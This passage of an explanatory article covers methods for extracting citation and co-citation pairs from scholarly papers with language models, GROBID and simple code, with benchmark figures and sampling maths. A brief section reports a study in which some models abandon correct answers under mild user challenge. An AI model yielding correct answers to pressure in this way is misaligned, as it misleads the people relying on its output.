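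| Task and dataset | One request | Split | Selected parts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, CEX | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Extraction, EXCITE | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| End-to-end, CEX | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| End-to-end, EXCITE | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Splitting the end-to-end task into two steps raised precision on EXCITE from 0.61 to 0.85 and recall from 0.53 to 0.79, while increasing running time by only about 5%. On CEX, the two steps were faster than one. Sending only selected parts of each document cut the time roughly in half, but can miss references scattered through footnotes.

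Splitting by page made extraction slightly worse, and on CEX it took more than twice as long. One likely reason for the worse extraction is that some references continue onto the next page. For co-citations, page breaks can also cut a footnote in half or separate an "ibid." from the note it points to. It is safer to split between footnotes or paragraphs, after replacing each "ibid." with the work it stands for.

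### Fine-tuning and routing

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to some of its weight matrices. A matrix W becomes

W + (α/r)·BA,

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 32, the correction has 262,144 trainable numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. Training on 1,832 examples required two data-center GPUs.

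Fine-tuning helped most on LinkedBooks, a set of mostly Italian references about Venice. Mistral's parsing F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.83 there, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Qwen gained 0.02 on both EXCITE and CEX, while Mistral gained 0.03 on EXCITE and less than 0.01 on CEX. Mistral's precision on LinkedBooks rose from 0.65 to 0.78 while its recall hardly changed, so the fine-tuned model mainly produced fewer wrong field values.

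However, the models were given each reference and only had to parse it, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning stops a model from adding works that the paper doesn't cite. The training examples also came from the same three datasets as the test examples. Zhu and colleagues write that they kept training documents out of the evaluation, but the untuned models' scores on CEX and EXCITE are identical to their scores on the complete datasets. It is therefore unclear which documents the comparison covers.

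Routing means sending each document to the system that handles it best. Zhu and colleagues suggest sending well-structured English papers to GROBID and multilingual or footnote-heavy ones to a fine-tuned language model, but they did not test this. Based on their scores, the average F1 would be roughly 0.79 if the two-step version of Mistral processed all 463 documents in CEX and EXCITE, and roughly 0.81 if GROBID processed the CEX articles instead. Even this small gain may be overstated, because GROBID had trained on data similar to CEX.

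Routing has other advantages, though. GROBID processed CEX in about a quarter of the time, and the names it returns come from the document rather than training memory.

### Replacing names with numbers

A model given only "[12]" can't identify the reference as Price, so nothing prompts it to add Merton. Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The backbone of science*, used this approach to find the references that mattered most to each article in five fields, from network science to stochastic finance. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B each article's full text with numeric markers. They withheld the cited works' titles, authors and DOIs so that the model would judge each reference by its role in the text rather than by its fame.

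Jeong and colleagues also used separate prompts for reading and formatting. In the first, they asked the model to list the numbers of the relevant references and explain each choice in a sentence or two. In the second, they gave the model only this answer and asked it to convert it to JSON. They ran the procedure with two definitions of relevance. For one, they asked for "significant" references, which establish the background of the research problem and the gap the article tries to fill. For the other, they asked the model to "identify and list the references that inspired this article". They didn't set a number of references to find in either case, but they also didn't mention that the answer might be "none".

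Jeong and colleagues did not measure false relations. They tested the extraction manually on a few dozen papers and describe the results as imperfect but reliable, but they give no counts. They also did not compare using numbers with using names, or a two-step procedure with a single step. Their networks contain only citations that were already in the articles' reference lists, so any number the model invented would have dropped out without being counted. The two definitions led to quite different selections: for articles with at least a few selected references, the share common to both lists averaged 26% to 35%. This is not an error rate, because the definitions set different criteria.

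If the model reported co-citations by reference number, it could not add a famous author from memory, and code could reject "[63]" if the article has only 50 references. But if the model misread "[12]" as "[13]", the wrong number would still pass this check.

The method also requires numbered citations. If an article uses footnotes or author–year citations, a program must first replace each one with the number of the right reference. GROBID linked only 70% to 82% of markers correctly in its developers' tests. The program would also have to remove names from the running text, such as "Price" in "Price's law [12]", or the model could still recognize the work.

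Having a model read the paper in one step and format the results in another should help if required fields encourage the model to fill them, as they may have done with GPT-5. The best evidence that this helps is the gain Zhu and colleagues got from extracting first and parsing second. If the first answer has a fixed layout, ordinary code can format it without adding references.

### Allowing "none" and asking again

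Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, introduced an early procedure of this kind, called ChatExtract. It extracts a material, a value and a unit from scientific articles:

1. The model reads each sentence and says whether it contains a value for the property in question.
2. If it does, the model receives a short passage consisting of that sentence, the one before it, and the article's title.
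3. If the passage has only one value, the model gives the material, value and unit in separate answers. If it has several, the model puts them in a table. The prompts say that data may be missing.
4. For tables, follow-up questions ask whether each entry is really in the passage and suggest that it may be wrong. The model must answer "yes" or "no", and a "no" removes the data.

The test set had 179 data points in 100 sentences, along with 1,912 sentences that contained numbers but no relevant data.

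| Model and procedure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full procedure | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4, no follow-up questions | 42.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-3.5, full procedure | 70.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5, no follow-up questions | 26.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5, new conversation for each question | 70.0% | 54.7% |

Going by these percentages, asking GPT-4 follow-up questions removed about 220 false data points and 20 true ones. Nearly all the false ones came from sentences with no relevant data. The equivalent in co-citation extraction would be a footnote that cites only one work. When each question started a new conversation, GPT-3.5 rejected more correct data and its precision did not improve.

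Polak and Morgan removed all the follow-up questions at once, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the second look, the yes-or-no format or the suggestion that the first answer might be wrong. They also never tested the procedure without the option to report missing data.

A later test was much less favorable. Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, used ChatExtract with three open-weight models to extract bandgaps (a property of semiconductors) from 200 randomly chosen papers. Only 37 of the papers contained any, with 220 records in all. The best version extracted 99 records, of which 43 were correct, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 20%. It did better on the 163 papers without bandgaps, making errors on only 5.

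Recall was low partly because ChatExtract could not read tables in this test, and tables contained up to 82 of the records. The models were also weaker than the best models of late 2026. The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) reports precision and recall from the high 80s to the mid-90s for some of the best current systems.

Ning and colleagues also sorted the errors of all twelve systems they tested into groups, which could overlap. In 265 cases, the material or value was not in the paper. More often, the system had picked a number from the paper that was not a bandgap (461 cases) or a material for which the paper gave no bandgap (394). If co-citation errors follow the same pattern, many false pairs will consist of works that the article does cite, so excluding works it doesn't cite will remove only some of the errors.

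### When doubt removes correct answers

An option to abstain can also remove many correct answers. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied short factual questions without a document. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 81 wrong answers that it repeated when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of them, and asking in a new conversation corrected none. Allowing the model to abstain also corrected none, but the model withheld 94% of these wrong answers, along with 62% of the answers that had been right both times.

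Suppose the same rates applied to 100 reported pairs, 20 of them false. The option would remove about 19 false pairs and 50 true ones. Precision would rise from 80% to about 96%, but only 30 of the 80 true pairs would remain. The rates could be very different for a stronger model that is given the article, so researchers should measure them on articles whose co-citations they already know.

Models also differ in how they respond when their answers are questioned. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged the answers of eleven models, sometimes proposing a different one. On moral questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 22 percentage points more often after a mild challenge than without one, while Claude Opus 5 barely changed. On arithmetic problems, one model recalculated and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. A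 follow-up question that improves one model's list of pairs could therefore make another's worse.

With yes-or-no questions, pressure shifted the models' answers toward "no". Huang and Zhang measured this bias by asking the same question in two opposite ways. For co-citations, the two versions could be "Does any footnote cite both works?" and "Do the footnotes always cite the two works separately?" Someone who answers consistently says "yes" to exactly one of them, so the bias is

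β = P(yes to the first) + P(yes to the second) − 1.

If a model outputs "yes" to the first version for 30% of pairs and to the second for 50%, β is −0.2, which indicates a bias toward "no". This bias reduces false pairs but also removes true ones.

Asking one yes-or-no question for every possible pair can also lower precision, because false pairs far outnumber true ones. An article with 50 references has 1,225 possible pairs. If 4% of them share a sentence, as in *Cell*, 49 pairs are true and 1,176 are false. A model that finds all the true pairs but wrongly says "yes" to just 1% of the others will add about 12 false ones, reducing its precision to 80%. Sending a 23,000-token article with every question would also require about 28 million tokens.

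Asking only about pairs that an earlier step has proposed takes less computation and is probably more accurate. If that step proposes the 49 true pairs and 20 false ones, the same 1% error rate would leave 0.2 false pairs on average. The real number would probably be higher, because a pair that looked plausible in the earlier step may look plausible again.

### Replacing memory with retrieved records

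A model can copy a work's details from a database record instead of writing them from memory. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the bibliographic entries of 931 papers. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. Accuracy was 92.7% for well-known papers and 65.0% for recent ones, which suggests that the models relied on memory despite having web search.

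The researchers then added a program that retrieves records from the Zotero Translation Server, which collects them from several databases, or from Crossref if that fails. They tried using it in two ways. In the first, the model called the program while writing the entry. In the second, the model finished its entry, the program retrieved the record, and the model revised the entry without any search tools. If the titles in the entry and the record differed too much, the entry stayed unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correct fields.

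| Model | Web search only | Record retrieved while writing | Record retrieved before revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | – | 94.9 |

Revision raised the share of completely correct entries to 78.3%. It also introduced errors into fewer correct fields (0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the model used the program while writing). Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the simpler task of comparing two entries without also searching.

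The gains may be smaller in practice. The researchers used the same program to build much of their answer key, so its records would tend to match the key. In the revision version, the program also seems to have received each paper's web address or DOI from the benchmark, whereas in the other version the model had to find it. Retrieval fully corrected only 14% of entries that described the wrong paper, compared with 58% of entries with one or two wrong fields.

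Retrieved records can help establish that two differently written references are to the same work, but they can't show that an article cites it. Tran found that a retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors if it contained the answer, but at most 16% if it didn't. A sentence without the answer could also turn up to 70% of correct answers into wrong ones. To determine whether an article cites a work, a model should therefore receive the footnote that contains the citations, not just a passage on the same subject.

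### A complete procedure

These results suggest using a language model only where reading is difficult and letting code do the rest:

1. GROBID or a language model extracts the references exactly as printed, and code numbers them.
2. GROBID or a language model links each in-text marker to a reference. Code expands ranges such as "[3–6]" and marks any unresolved "ibid." as unresolved.
3. Code lists the reference numbers in each sentence, paragraph or footnote.
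4. Code forms the pairs.
5. A person checks a random sample of the pairs against the PDF.

The fourth step takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
from itertools import combinations

passages = {"note 12": [4], "note 13": [4, 9], "note 14": [2, 9, 9]}

for passage, refs in passages.items():
    for a, b in combinations(sorted(set(refs)), 2):
        print(a, b, passage)
```

The program prints the pair 4 and 9 for note 13, and the pair 2 and 9 for note 14. Note 12 produces no pair because it cites only one work, and the repeated 9 in note 14 counts once. The program never adds a work to a note just because scholars often cite it alongside another. It still produces false pairs if there is a mistake in an earlier step.

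A language model is most useful in the second step, for resolving references such as "the handbook mentioned above". This task requires names in the input, so using numbers alone can't prevent the model from relying on memorized information. Instead, the prompt can include one passage and the numbered reference list, with instructions to answer with a number or "unclear". Code should reject any other answer.

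The model should also copy the words on which it based its decision. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes software that, once the model opens a quotation, lets it continue only with text that appears in the source. With this restriction, 98% to 100% of the quotations matched the source exactly, compared with as few as 37% on one dataset without it. An exact quotation can still be irrelevant, so the checks on its markers are still necessary.

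Researchers have tested some steps of this procedure together, but apparently not all of them. Zhu and colleagues tested reference extraction and parsing together, and GROBID's developers tested reference extraction and marker linking together. Colavizza and colleagues used code to form millions of passage-level pairs, but started from publishers' XML rather than PDFs. None of them measured how many false pairs remain after running every step on a PDF. Marker linking is probably the weakest step, since GROBID's linking errors would remove true pairs and create false ones.

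### How many pairs to check

If a share p of the reported pairs is false, the probability of finding no false pair in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 0.01, this is about 0.049. A researcher who checks 300 random pairs and finds no errors can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of the reported pairs are false. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the false share is approximately 3/n, which is 2% for 150 pairs and 0.5% for 600.

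Finding a few errors does not make the sample useless, but it raises the limit:

| False pairs found among 300 | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A good procedure will often produce an error or two in a sample. If 0.5% of its pairs are false, a sample of 300 will contain at least one false pair 78% of the time. Researchers who find an error and correct the procedure need to draw a new sample, because the first came from the output of the uncorrected procedure.

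The sample must come from the whole list of pairs. Checking every pair from a few articles is easier but much less informative, since one false reference can produce dozens of false pairs in the same article. The limit applies only to the list as a whole. If most of the pairs come from recent English articles, a sample of 300 may contain hardly any from German footnotes, which would need their own sample. In a list of a million pairs, an error rate of 1% means 10,000 false pairs.

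This sample measures precision, not recall, because it contains only pairs that the procedure reported. To estimate recall, a person has to choose passages at random, list every co-cited pair in them, and count how many the procedure found. Comparing prompts requires both samples, because a stricter prompt can achieve high precision by reporting very few pairs.
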